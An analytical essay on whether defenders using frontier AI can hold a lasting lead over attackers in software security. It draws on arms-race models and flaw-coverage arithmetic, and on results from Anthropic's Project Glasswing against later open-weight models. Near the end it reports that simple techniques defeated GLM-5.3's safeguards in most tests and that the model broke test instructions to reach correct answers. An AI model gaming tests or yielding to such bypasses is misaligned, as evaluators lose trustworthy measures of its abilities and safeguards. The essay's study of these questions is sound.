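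*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that a fixed level of performance gets 5 to 10 times cheaper to run each year, while running the newest models gets 3 to 18 times more expensive, because they are larger and do more work on each problem. Even at the low end of both ranges, a defender who uses this year's best model pays 15 times as much as an attacker who repeats last year's best result. The defender may get far more for the money, but if the attacker needs only last year's result, the defender has to find a use for the better model that is worth 15 times the price.

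### When spending settles and when it runs away

None of these figures takes account of how each side reacts to the other. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and pacifist, studied that problem in the arms races of the early 20th century. In his model, *x* is one country's yearly spending on arms, *y* is its rival's, and two equations describe how fast each changes:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

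d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The first term in each equation represents fear. The constant *k* measures how strongly the first country reacts to its rival's spending, and *l* measures how strongly the rival reacts to the first country's. The second term represents the burden of a country's own spending, which Richardson called fatigue and expense. The larger *a* and *b* are, the more each country's current spending discourages it from spending more. The last terms, *g* and *h*, represent grievance or ambition, which push spending up whatever the other side does. Negative values would represent goodwill.

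Spending settles if *ab* is greater than *kl*, that is, if the burdens together outweigh the fears. The first country then ends up spending

*x* = (*bg* + *kh*) / (*ab* − *kl*).

If *kl* is greater than *ab* and both sides have some grievance, spending grows without limit.

Suppose the rival permanently adds a dollar to its budget. The first country will eventually add *k*/*a* dollars in reply, and the rival will answer each of those with *l*/*b* dollars of its own. The original dollar therefore leads the rival to add another (*k*/*a*) × (*l*/*b*) dollars. If that amount is less than a dollar, each round of reactions is smaller than the one before and they die out, but if it is more than a dollar, each round is larger.

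For example, if both countries have a fear of 0.4, a burden of 0.5 and a grievance that adds $1 billion a year to their budgets, each country's spending settles at $10 billion a year. A small rise in fear, to 0.45, doubles that to $20 billion. If fear rises to 0.6, spending never settles and eventually grows by about 10% a year.

A defender who wants a permanent lead might insist on spending $1.20 for every dollar the attacker spends. Under Richardson's condition, the race then settles only if the attacker adds less than 83 cents for every extra dollar from the defender. If both sides insist on outspending each other, it cannot settle.

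The attacker's reaction therefore matters as much as the defender's wealth. Spam gangs do not raise their budgets when the world buys better filters, and some probably give up, so a defender can outspend them at a stable cost. Two governments that each see the other's lead as a threat are much closer to Richardson's runaway case.

The model is a rough guide at best. Richardson found that it closely fitted European military budgets from 1909 to 1913, but those years gave him only a handful of data points. It sets no upper limit on spending, whereas real countries run out of money, make peace or go to war. It also tracks spending rather than capability, so a follower that can match an old advance for a small fraction of its original price may keep up without raising its own spending much.

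Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The companies may be spending more out of fear of each other, as in a runaway race, but both also have more demand from customers than they can currently meet.

### Customers who pay for the frontier

An AI company can help pay for its lead by selling products based on it, whereas the US Navy had to pay for its bombes with public money. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Its operating expenses were $17.5 billion, including about $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Customers were therefore covering nearly all of the company's operating expenses, including research.

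Revenue has also kept pace with costs so far. In *An update on AI's most important number*, Epoch AI's You and Bye (2026) report that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. This is the best reply to the claim that no defender can pay a growing cost, because a leader can keep paying if its income grows as fast as its costs.

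The two companies' revenue cannot keep tripling for ever, because it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. Anthropic's growth has already slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, although growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue more than fourfold in a year.

The company has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is around 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Lenders provide some of the money for its expansion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind one Anthropic building programme, announced when the company's annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Broadcom, which profits when Anthropic uses more of the chips it helps make, agreed to absorb part of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying.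 Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. But lenders are relying on future revenue, and if it falls short, the leader may have to cut back just when a defender depends on it.

Followers can also reduce the income that pays for the leader's next advance. Lower prices on new versions, along with discounts, reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and Nolan suggests that cheaper competitors may have been one reason. A customer who can get last year's capability for a thirteenth of the price will pay extra for the newest model only if the difference matters to them.

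In Richardson's terms, paying customers reduce the burden of spending. This makes high spending easier to bear, but it also makes a race less likely to settle, because the followers have customers too. Customers mostly pay for what is useful to them, such as writing software. Defenders benefit when the same model is also good at finding flaws, but they have little say over what the company improves next.

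### Technology that is hard to copy

A leader's costs matter less if followers cannot copy its work at any reasonable price. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) argue that advanced weapons have become this hard to copy. Before the First World War, Germany needed only a few years to build battleships to match Britain's Dreadnought. A century later, China had far more trouble matching the American F-22 fighter, despite extensive spying. Gilli and Gilli say this is because modern weapons have become too complex to copy from plans alone. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the experience of the organisations that build them, so a spy cannot easily steal it.

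This agrees with Mansfield's finding for one product in seven, and it also fits AI hardware. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's own chips, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. But the Chinese company Z.ai made GLM-5.3, which is only about half a year behind the best closed models in hacking ability, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The difficulty of copying the chips has not led to an equally long lead in model capabilities.

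Each fighter plane has to be built in a factory, while a trained model is a file that anyone who obtains it can run without knowing how to train one. Complexity therefore protects a leader well against followers who have to build everything themselves, but hardly at all once somebody publishes or steals a finished model of the same ability. A design that is too difficult for rivals to copy is also usually expensive for the leader to improve.

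### A lead in only a few areas

A defender may not need to be ahead in everything. The US Navy wanted to read one family of German ciphers, and the bombes it used for this cost about $7 million in total. A bank that wants to detect fraudulent payments does not need the world's best model for chemistry or translation.

Specialising reduces the cost but does not by itself slow its growth. Suppose a defender can protect itself for a tenth of what it would cost to lead in every area. If the cost of this narrower lead also triples every year, it will reach the original cost of leading in every area in just over two years. The saving lasts longer if progress in the chosen area is slower or has a natural limit.

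AI also makes it harder to fund a lead in only one field, because the same general model often performs best in many fields. Finding the weakness in HAWK with Claude Mythos Preview took only about $100,000 of computing, but Anthropic first had to train a frontier model. A defender can avoid that expense by renting access, but then it has the best tools only while their owner stays ahead and refuses to rent them to attackers.

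A narrow lead also works only if attackers cannot switch to another method. U-boat commanders had to use the cipher their navy gave them, so the Allies could concentrate on breaking it. But if a bank becomes very good at spotting fraudulent payments, a criminal can try to bribe one of its employees instead.

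## What "permanent" demands, and whether the race ever settles

Paying for a lead does not guarantee that it holds. A criminal may bribe an employee, or a rival may get ahead for a few months. Suppose the chance of such a failure is 5% every year. The chance of avoiding one is then about 90% over two years (0.95²) and about 8% over fifty (0.95⁵⁰). If the risk instead starts at 5% and halves every year, the chance of never failing is about 90%.

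Let *r*₁ be the chance of failure in the first year, *r*₂ the chance in the second if the defence has held until then, and so on. The chance of holding for ever is

(1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × (1 − *r*₃) × …

As long as failure is not certain in any single year, this product stays above zero only if *r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + … adds up to a finite total. If the risk starts at 5% and halves every year, the total is 10%. If it stays at 5%, the total grows without limit. The total also grows without limit if the risk falls too slowly, for example if it is 5% in the first year, 5%/2 in the second, 5%/3 in the third, and so on.

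| Yearly chance of failure | Holds for 10 years | Holds for 50 years | Holds for 1,000 years | Holds for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5% | 60% | 8% | Almost 0% | 0% |
| 5% divided by the number of the year | 86% | 80% | 69% | 0% |
| 5%, halving every year | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A defender could accept either of the falling risks if it needed protection for fifty years, but only the one that halves if it needed protection permanently.

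The philosopher Toby Ord applies this reasoning to risks that could destroy humanity's long-term potential. He uses "existential security" for a state in which such risk is low and stays low (Aird, 2020, *What is existential security*). At a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity would last 100 centuries on average. If the risk fell from that level by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering such a catastrophe would be better than 90%. Ord therefore proposes a "risk budget" for the whole future. Aird adds that a constant risk can also be acceptable if it is tiny and the period is finite. A defender who wanted a 90% chance of lasting fifty years would need a constant risk of about 0.2% a year.

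Ord thinks constant effort could make risk fall over time, because some work also reduces the danger in many later periods. Fixing a flaw or lengthening a key does this. But much of the effort in a defence that depends on a lead goes into countering current attacks, and the defender has to repeat it when the attacks change. A defender who stays the same distance ahead of improving attackers may well face about the same risk every year, which is not enough for permanent protection.

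### Lapses that a defender can recover from

The 8% figure is based on treating any failure as final, but most failures in the history of codes and malware were not. Bletchley Park lost the ability to read the U-boats' messages for ten and a half months, then regained it. British hospitals reopened after WannaCry. For lapses like these, the average damage matters more than the chance of avoiding every one. If a lapse costs $1 billion and has a 5% chance of happening each year, a defender should expect to lose an average of $50 million a year, and can compare that with the price of a longer lead.

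An unrecoverable failure leaves no later chance to do better. Ord's examples are extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent dystopia. Many other losses are final for the people who suffer them but not for society. A patient whose records become public cannot make them secret again, but the hospital can still protect other patients' records.

Being able to recover from a lapse can protect a defender as much as having a lead. Suppose lapses still happen with a 5% chance each year, but only one in twenty is unrecoverable. The yearly risk of an unrecoverable failure is then 0.25%, and the chance of avoiding one for fifty years rises from 8% to 88%. But because the yearly risk stays constant, the chance of avoiding one for a thousand years is only 8%.

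Some lapses are also irreversible. If a thief publishes the parameters of the defender's best model, the defender can repair its network, but it cannot recall the model or restore its lead over those who download it.

### When growth on both sides favours the defender

Risk could also fall if growth in both attack and defence eventually favours the defender. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's zero-day model, such growth helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

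The model is simple enough to work by hand. A system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender, searching independently, finds *D* and fixes them. On average the attacker is left with

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

flaws that still work. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds the same share *p*, this comes to 100*p*(1 − *p*).

| Share each side finds | Flaws the attacker finds | Of those, already fixed | Left for the attacker |
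|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 90% | 90 | 81 | 9 |
| 99% | 99 | 98 | 1 |

Better tools give the attacker more flaws to exploit when both sides find few flaws, because they mostly find different ones. When both sides find nearly all the flaws, the defender has already fixed most of what the attacker finds.

The value of a lead also depends on what share of the flaws the defender finds. If there are 100 flaws, both sides find 10%, and the defender alone then doubles its share to 20%, the attacker still has 8 flaws to use instead of 9. But if the defender finds 99%, even an attacker who finds every flaw has only one left to use. At that point the defender only needs to keep its coverage at 99%, whether or not it is more capable than the attacker.

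One flaw may still be enough for an attacker. If each side has a 99% chance of finding any given flaw, there is a 63% chance that the attacker has at least one that works. The defender would have to find about 99.9% of the flaws to bring that below 10%. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the basic pattern holds if later flaws are harder to find, but their model does not estimate what such a thorough search would cost.

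They find the same pattern in ground invasions. When armies are small, an attacker can concentrate its troops where the line is thin. As armies grow, the defender can fill the whole front, and attackers generally need more troops than the defender to break through a well-held position. The pattern appears whenever an attacker must break through somewhere to succeed, a fully defended point is safe, and the defender can eventually defend every point fully but leaves gaps an attacker can find until then.

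Missile defence probably does not meet these conditions. Suppose the defender fires one interceptor at each missile, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its target. One missile in ten gets through, so 10 missiles land one hit and 100 land ten. A ship could prevent this only by filling the air with interceptors, which would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect growth on both sides to keep favouring the attacker. An AI system that stopped a fixed 90% of attacks would also let more through as the number of attacks rose.

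### Do attackers and defenders find the same flaws?

The flaw model assumes that the two sides search independently, but the defender benefits if they tend to find the same flaws. Suppose 50 of the 100 flaws are easy and each side finds 90% of those, while the other 50 are hard and each side finds 10%. Each side still finds half of the flaws, but the attacker is left with 9 that the defender missed instead of 25, because both have found mostly the easy ones.

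In 2026 the maintainers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, saw such overlap grow. Willison (2026) quotes one maintainer, Willy Tarreau, as saying that reports to the project's security list had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day. Every day, different people were now reporting the same bug, which had never happened before. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* reports that Torvalds, who leads the project, also complained of "enormous duplication", and that the project's documentation noted that flaws found with AI are often found by several researchers on the same day.

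Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) at the security company AISLE measured the overlap directly in *HoF-Bench*, which gave ten inexpensive AI models code with 95 known flaws. All ten models found the same 21 flaws and missed the same 11. If each model had found as many flaws as it did but independently of the others, fewer than one flaw would be expected in either group. The overlap may be smaller in practice, because the test told the models which files to examine and used only flaws that AISLE's AI tools had already found.

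A defender who used these ten models would fix the 21 easy flaws before many attackers could exploit them. But the 11 that all ten missed would stay open, and an attacker with a better model might find them. Nine of the 11 were in programs written in C, an older language still used for much of the internet's basic software. Using different models finds slightly more flaws than repeating the best one. Four searches by the best model found 65 flaws, while one search by each of the four best found 68 on average.

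### Finding a flaw is not fixing it

The model also assumes that the defender fixes every flaw it finds before anyone can exploit that flaw. Suppose there are 100 flaws and both sides find 99% of them, but only 80% of the defender's fixes reach users in time. The attacker then has about 21 usable flaws instead of one. Publishing a fix can also help the attacker, because it shows where the flaw is, as Lee (2026) describes in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*.

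Finding flaws faster can overwhelm the people who fix them. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, treats known flaws as a queue. If an organisation learns of 50 flaws a month that need fixing and can fix 40, the backlog grows by 10 a month. If AI doubled the rate of discovery, the backlog would grow by 60 a month. Firefox's team spends 27% of its engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*.

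Faghani also simulated a network of 260 connected systems in which AI found flaws eight times as fast as before. Faghani writes in the summary that dividing a network into separate parts can limit the spread of an attack more effectively than faster repair alone. But in the reported figures for a network with a few central hubs, the risk score was 0.83 after dividing the network, 0.66 after doubling repair capacity, and 0.62 after doing both. The simulation used assumed values rather than data from real organisations, so the results support the general point about backlogs better than they support any particular remedy.

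### New flaws

The last assumption is that nobody adds new flaws. In Faghani's model, the stock of undiscovered flaws eventually runs out if no new ones arrive, but not if developers keep adding them. Suppose they add 20 flaws a year, and a search at the end of each year finds and fixes half of those present. The stock settles at 20 after each search and climbs back to 40 before the next. If the search finds and fixes 90%, the stock settles at about 2 and climbs to 22.

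The race can settle even though the flaws never run out. The defender has to keep searching, but not harder every year if developers add flaws at a steady rate. If AI doubles the amount of new code and the same share of it is flawed, the stock of flaws doubles too. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence would win decisively if defenders could find a large majority of their flaws, and find them faster than new ones arrive.

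### Can anyone run out of flaws to find?

Security experts have argued for years over whether flaws are sparse or dense. Dan Geer, quoted in OODA Loop's *vulnerabilities the search for buried treasure and the us government*, compares removing one flaw from six, which makes a system noticeably safer, with removing one from six thousand, which makes no detectable difference.

In *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* (2014), Schneier thought that flaws were plentiful but that some were much easier to find than others. He noted that Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, went unnoticed for two years before two researchers found it independently within two days of each other. Fixing the easy-to-find flaws could therefore still do a lot of good.

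The case that flaws are sparse became stronger in April 2026. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla announced fixes for 271 flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found in Firefox, and declared: "The defects are finite". Mozilla said that an excellent human researcher could have found any of the flaws it had seen, and argued that Firefox is built in separate parts so that people can understand it. It also warned that this could change if AI-written code became too complex for people to follow. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), Schneier agreed that the technology favours defenders, provided they can get fixes to users quickly.

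In November OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 more flaws in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). The drop from the earlier 271 does not establish that fewer flaws remain, because the two searches may have differed in effort and developers had changed the browser in between. Official counts do not settle the question either. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, caution that companies do not have to give public identifiers to flaws they discover themselves. Firefox has also begun to list separately some flaws that it used to group together, which raises its count without making the browser any less safe.

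Spring (2023) makes the opposing argument in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, concluding that undiscovered flaws are essentially unlimited in practice. The argument starts from Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result on the halting problem and implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether it can behave insecurely. Spring advises organisations to concentrate on distributing fixes quickly and building systems that can withstand attacks.

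Like Cohen's proof about viruses, the theorem rules out a method that works on every program. It does not show that any particular program has infinitely many flaws, and programmers have proved some programs secure. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* takes the number of flaws in any fixed system to be finite. But Spring also observes that what counts as a flaw depends on how an organisation uses its software. A server that answers questions from anyone on the internet may be working as intended in one company and be a security hole in another. A change in how software is used can therefore create a flaw even when the code stays the same.

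*Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026) proves that a single program can have infinitely many flaws, and presents this as settling the debate. But the program in the proof writes a new piece of flawed code each time it runs. This is an extreme case of developers adding flaws, and it leaves open whether defenders can exhaust the flaws in a program that stays the same. The paper also cites estimates that no more than about 6% of published flaws are ever exploited, so a defender may not need to find them all.

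Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) offers a compromise that fits this evidence fairly well. Flaws in one heavily studied program, such as a browser, may be few enough for researchers to make real progress, but there is an enormous amount of other software, and it changes quickly. Firefox may get close to the 99% row of the table while a hospital's old booking system stays near the top. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes that many organisations also run software they wrote themselves, which no browser maker's search will cover.

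### If capabilities reach a ceiling

The race would also settle if attackers' abilities stopped improving. Followers would eventually match the leader, but no new kinds of attack would appear, so defenders could work through the existing ones. Ord mentions such a technological ceiling as one reason risk might decline over the centuries.

People's safety at the ceiling would depend on the offence-defence balance there. In the flaw model, the attacker would keep 25 usable flaws if both sides got stuck at finding 50% of flaws, but only about one if they got stuck at 99%. Pilz and colleagues likewise argue that, for AI in general, safety near a ceiling depends on whether the capability itself favours attack or defence.

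The search for flaws in a fixed program has a clear limit, because the program contains only so many. Other forms of attack, such as deceiving people, have no such clear limit. It is also hard to tell when a limit has been reached. Experts had studied the encryption scheme SIKE for five years without breaking it when an attack broke it in an hour on an ordinary computer.

### Has the balance ever changed much?

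Some writers on AI expect it to have little effect on the balance between attack and defense, because earlier technologies seem to have left that balance much as it was. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor brought down the internet. Reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. War deaths per capita varied greatly between 1400 and 2013 but had almost no long-term trend. This may be because every attacker also has something to defend, so a technology that makes attacking easier also exposes its users.

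War deaths are a poor measure of the balance between offence and defence, since they also depend on politics, medicine and how often countries decide to fight. The balance has certainly shifted in particular kinds of fighting. Cannon made castle walls much less useful, and Garfinkel and Dafoe note that historians often blame the slaughter of the First World War on generals who had not understood how much machine guns and barbed wire favoured defence. A national average can also hide a change in what one person can do. Someone acting alone can kill far more people with a modern rifle than with a sword, and may have little to defend.

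Past stability is also weak evidence about a threshold that nobody has crossed. If attackers need a certain level of ability to cause a catastrophe, none will occur until somebody reaches that level. Even a stable balance may carry the same risk of failure every year. At 5% a year, a defence has a 60% chance of lasting its first ten years, so a decade without failure is weak evidence that it will last fifty.

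## Giving defenders a stronger AI first: Project Glasswing and its results

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and build working attacks on them with little human help. The company withheld it from general release and gave it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a comparable model. Glasswing is the nearest thing yet to a public test of a head start, because outsiders can estimate when the lead began and ended and count some of the repairs made in between.

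### Who got the model

Anthropic named twelve launch partners, including itself. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 organisations it did not name. IBM joined in May, and on 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's terms already barred companies under Chinese or Russian control. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before Anthropic announced the project, so their head start began in March.

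Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In August it committed another $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Together these sums are less than half a percent of the nearly $40 billion Anthropic spends each year on computing and infrastructure. They don't include the cost of training the model or the sales Anthropic gave up by restricting it.

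According to Mosk, Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from better reasoning about code and a greater ability to work alone. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for hacking. Other companies were improving these general abilities too, so they were likely to build a similar model without copying anything.

OpenAI has its own defensive programme, Daybreak. In June it also made its specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable and less restrictive. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that this model beat Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

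### How long the lead lasted

Anthropic's lead over other closed models was brief. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 on 23 April, sixteen days after Glasswing began. On the hardest tasks in AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Today. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. It succeeded in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview in three.

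Mythos Preview kept a clearer lead in building attacks from known flaws. ExploitBench tests this skill on 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing body, reports scores of 57.2% for Mythos Preview and 40.7% for GPT-5.5 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). OpenAI restricted high-risk uses of GPT-5.5, so its release probably helped attackers less than an equally capable open-weight model would have.

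Defenders therefore had more reason to watch the open-weight models. AISI used two kinds of test to measure how far these models lagged. First, it gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones suited to a technical person with little knowledge of security to ones suited to an expert with at least ten years' experience. It also placed models in simulated company networks, where they had to carry out a long attack on their own. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

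GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. It got only as far in the 32-step attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than tasks. The networks also had no human defenders, so the results do not show how a model would do against a company that was watching for intruders. The two tests produced the estimate of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in 2025.

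The follower was also cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for the closed Opus 4.6. A full run in the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6. A run with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19, but that model did not get as far.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and also found it level with Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. It was still well short of Mythos Preview, scoring 21.4% on ExploitBench, less than half of Mythos Preview's score. In early July, three months after the launch, the partners still had a much better tool than anyone could download.

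Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. The company had trained it specifically to find flaws, and considered it capable enough at hacking to withhold the parameters for two weeks while selected security firms tested it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai then released the parameters under a licence that lets anyone use and alter the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks after the announcement was 28 August, 143 days after Glasswing launched.

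Anthropic treated this as the end of the head start. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They also cite CAISI's 17 September assessment, which found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

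### Why the estimates of the lag differ

| Who measured it | Open-weight model | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated attacks on networks | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several hacking tests combined | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | An index of hacking tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | The best available on each day | An index of all abilities | 4 months |

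The 6-to-7-month figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. By that estimate, GLM-5.3 at its release was about as good as the best closed models of February, which came before Mythos Preview. But Anthropic considered GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos Preview, which would make the lag less than five months.

Part of the disagreement is about what it means to catch up. Barry compares scores on an index, while Fasano and colleagues point to one important ability, building a complete attack without human help, which both models have even if Mythos Preview is better at it. For a defender, the more useful date is when attackers can first exploit the software it runs, which can happen well before they match the leader.

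The lag also depends on the type of task, since an open-weight model may do well on a short problem but fail to finish a 32-step attack. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 had stalled in the network because it lacked a hacking skill or because it was poor at long tasks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

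Sudden jumps in capability make it harder to forecast from past lags. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. If open-weight models had stayed 4 to 7 months behind the trend, they would have needed 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview, which they would have done in March 2027 at the earliest. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict how quickly open-weight models would repeat this jump. If Fasano and colleagues are right about GLM-5.3, they needed less than half that time.

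Benchmark scores can also overstate a model's ability. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular. GLM-5.3 succeeded at some multi-stage attacks, but in separate tests it broke its instructions. A model that reaches an answer by breaking the rules of a test may do worse when it can't break them.

Even on the longest of these estimates, the head start was short compared with the time it takes to repair software. Researchers conventionally give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the flaw. A maker that learned of one on 1 June could therefore meet that deadline and still have no fix ready when GLM-5.3 came out at the end of August. Users would then have needed more time to install the fix.

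### From a finding to a fix

Anthropic publishes separate figures for its partners' software and for the open-source projects it scans itself. The open-source figures are much more detailed. Anyone can read and reuse open-source code, and the people who maintain it are often volunteers.

Anthropic published the first results on 22 May in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical severity. Six outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of these. About 91% were real flaws, and 62% were both real and of high or critical severity.

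Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. Anthropic explained that most of the reports were less than 90 days old and that it had probably missed some fixes, because maintainers do not always announce them. It also acknowledged that it was adding to the workload of maintainers who were already overworked. Some had asked it to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to fix, but this average presumably covers only flaws already fixed, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

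Anthropic's later totals include flaws of every severity, so they are not directly comparable with the 530 and 75. For May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the number of flaws Anthropic had reported, and *Project Glasswing* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) gives the number fixed. The November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), last updated on 2 November.

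| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Findings by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a fix doubled, but the number without one tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic's total of reported flaws rose by about 150 a week, while maintainers fixed about 23 a week. A count of 421 fixes in early September implies that maintainers' pace stayed between roughly 20 and 27 a week throughout. At 23 a week, they would need almost four years to fix the 4,458 flaws still unfixed in November, although some of those reports will turn out to be wrong or not worth acting on.

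Most findings had not reached a maintainer. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. That left about 28,000 findings that had reached neither a reviewer nor a maintainer. Anthropic says human checking is the rate-limiting step. It also had not yet reported many flaws it had confirmed, because it lacked the capacity.

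VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher about the programme. It compares the 37,966 findings with the 217 marked as fixed, only 15 more than in September, and calls the result a staggering failure. VulnCheck sells information about which flaws attackers are exploiting, so it benefits if customers believe that most new flaws can wait, while Anthropic benefits if they believe the opposite.

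The 217 figure comes from Anthropic's public ledger, a list of individual findings, while the dashboard counts all 629 fixes that Anthropic knows of. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an earlier VulnCheck post, noted a similar mismatch in September, when the ledger listed 202 fixes and the dashboard 421. Garrity suspected that nobody was reviewing the ledger closely. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches and names the project a flaw affects only after the time allowed for a fix has passed, so the ledger is a poor guide to how fast maintainers are working. Even the dashboard's 629 fixes are less than 2% of all findings.

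VulnCheck also argues that the roughly 1,670 findings marked as duplicates show other people discovering the flaws while Anthropic was slow to report them. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same flaw as another Anthropic finding, so the duplicates mostly show Claude finding the same flaws more than once. Garrity's better evidence of delay is that 18 of the flaws whose details were public by September had a fix before Anthropic reported them.

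### What the partners did with their lead

The partners own their code and employ people to repair it. According to Anthropic's May update, the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, and several of them were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. The security company Palo Alto Networks put more than five times the usual number of fixes into its latest release. But Anthropic chose these examples, and it did not report in the update how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

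Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, used public records of software flaws instead. He compared 13 Glasswing organisations (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms between October 2025 and September 2026. Anthropic's terms barred the Chinese firms from joining throughout that period, so none could move from one group to the other. The Chinese firms had other AI tools, including Chinese models, so the study estimates what Mythos Preview added beyond such tools.

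Mosk's method compares growth rates. Suppose the number of flaws a Glasswing company publishes each month triples from 30 to 90, while a Chinese company's number grows by half, from 2 to 3. The method would attribute a doubling (3 ÷ 1.5) to Glasswing. This is correct only if both counts would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing. Mosk found no clear difference in growth before the partners got access, and no effect when he pretended the launch had happened a year earlier.

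He estimates that access raised the number of flaws a Glasswing organisation published each month by about 120%, or 36, from an average of 29. The number of flaws that could do the most damage rose about two and a half times. The increase included both flaws that automatic tests can easily confirm and subtler mistakes, such as missing permission checks.

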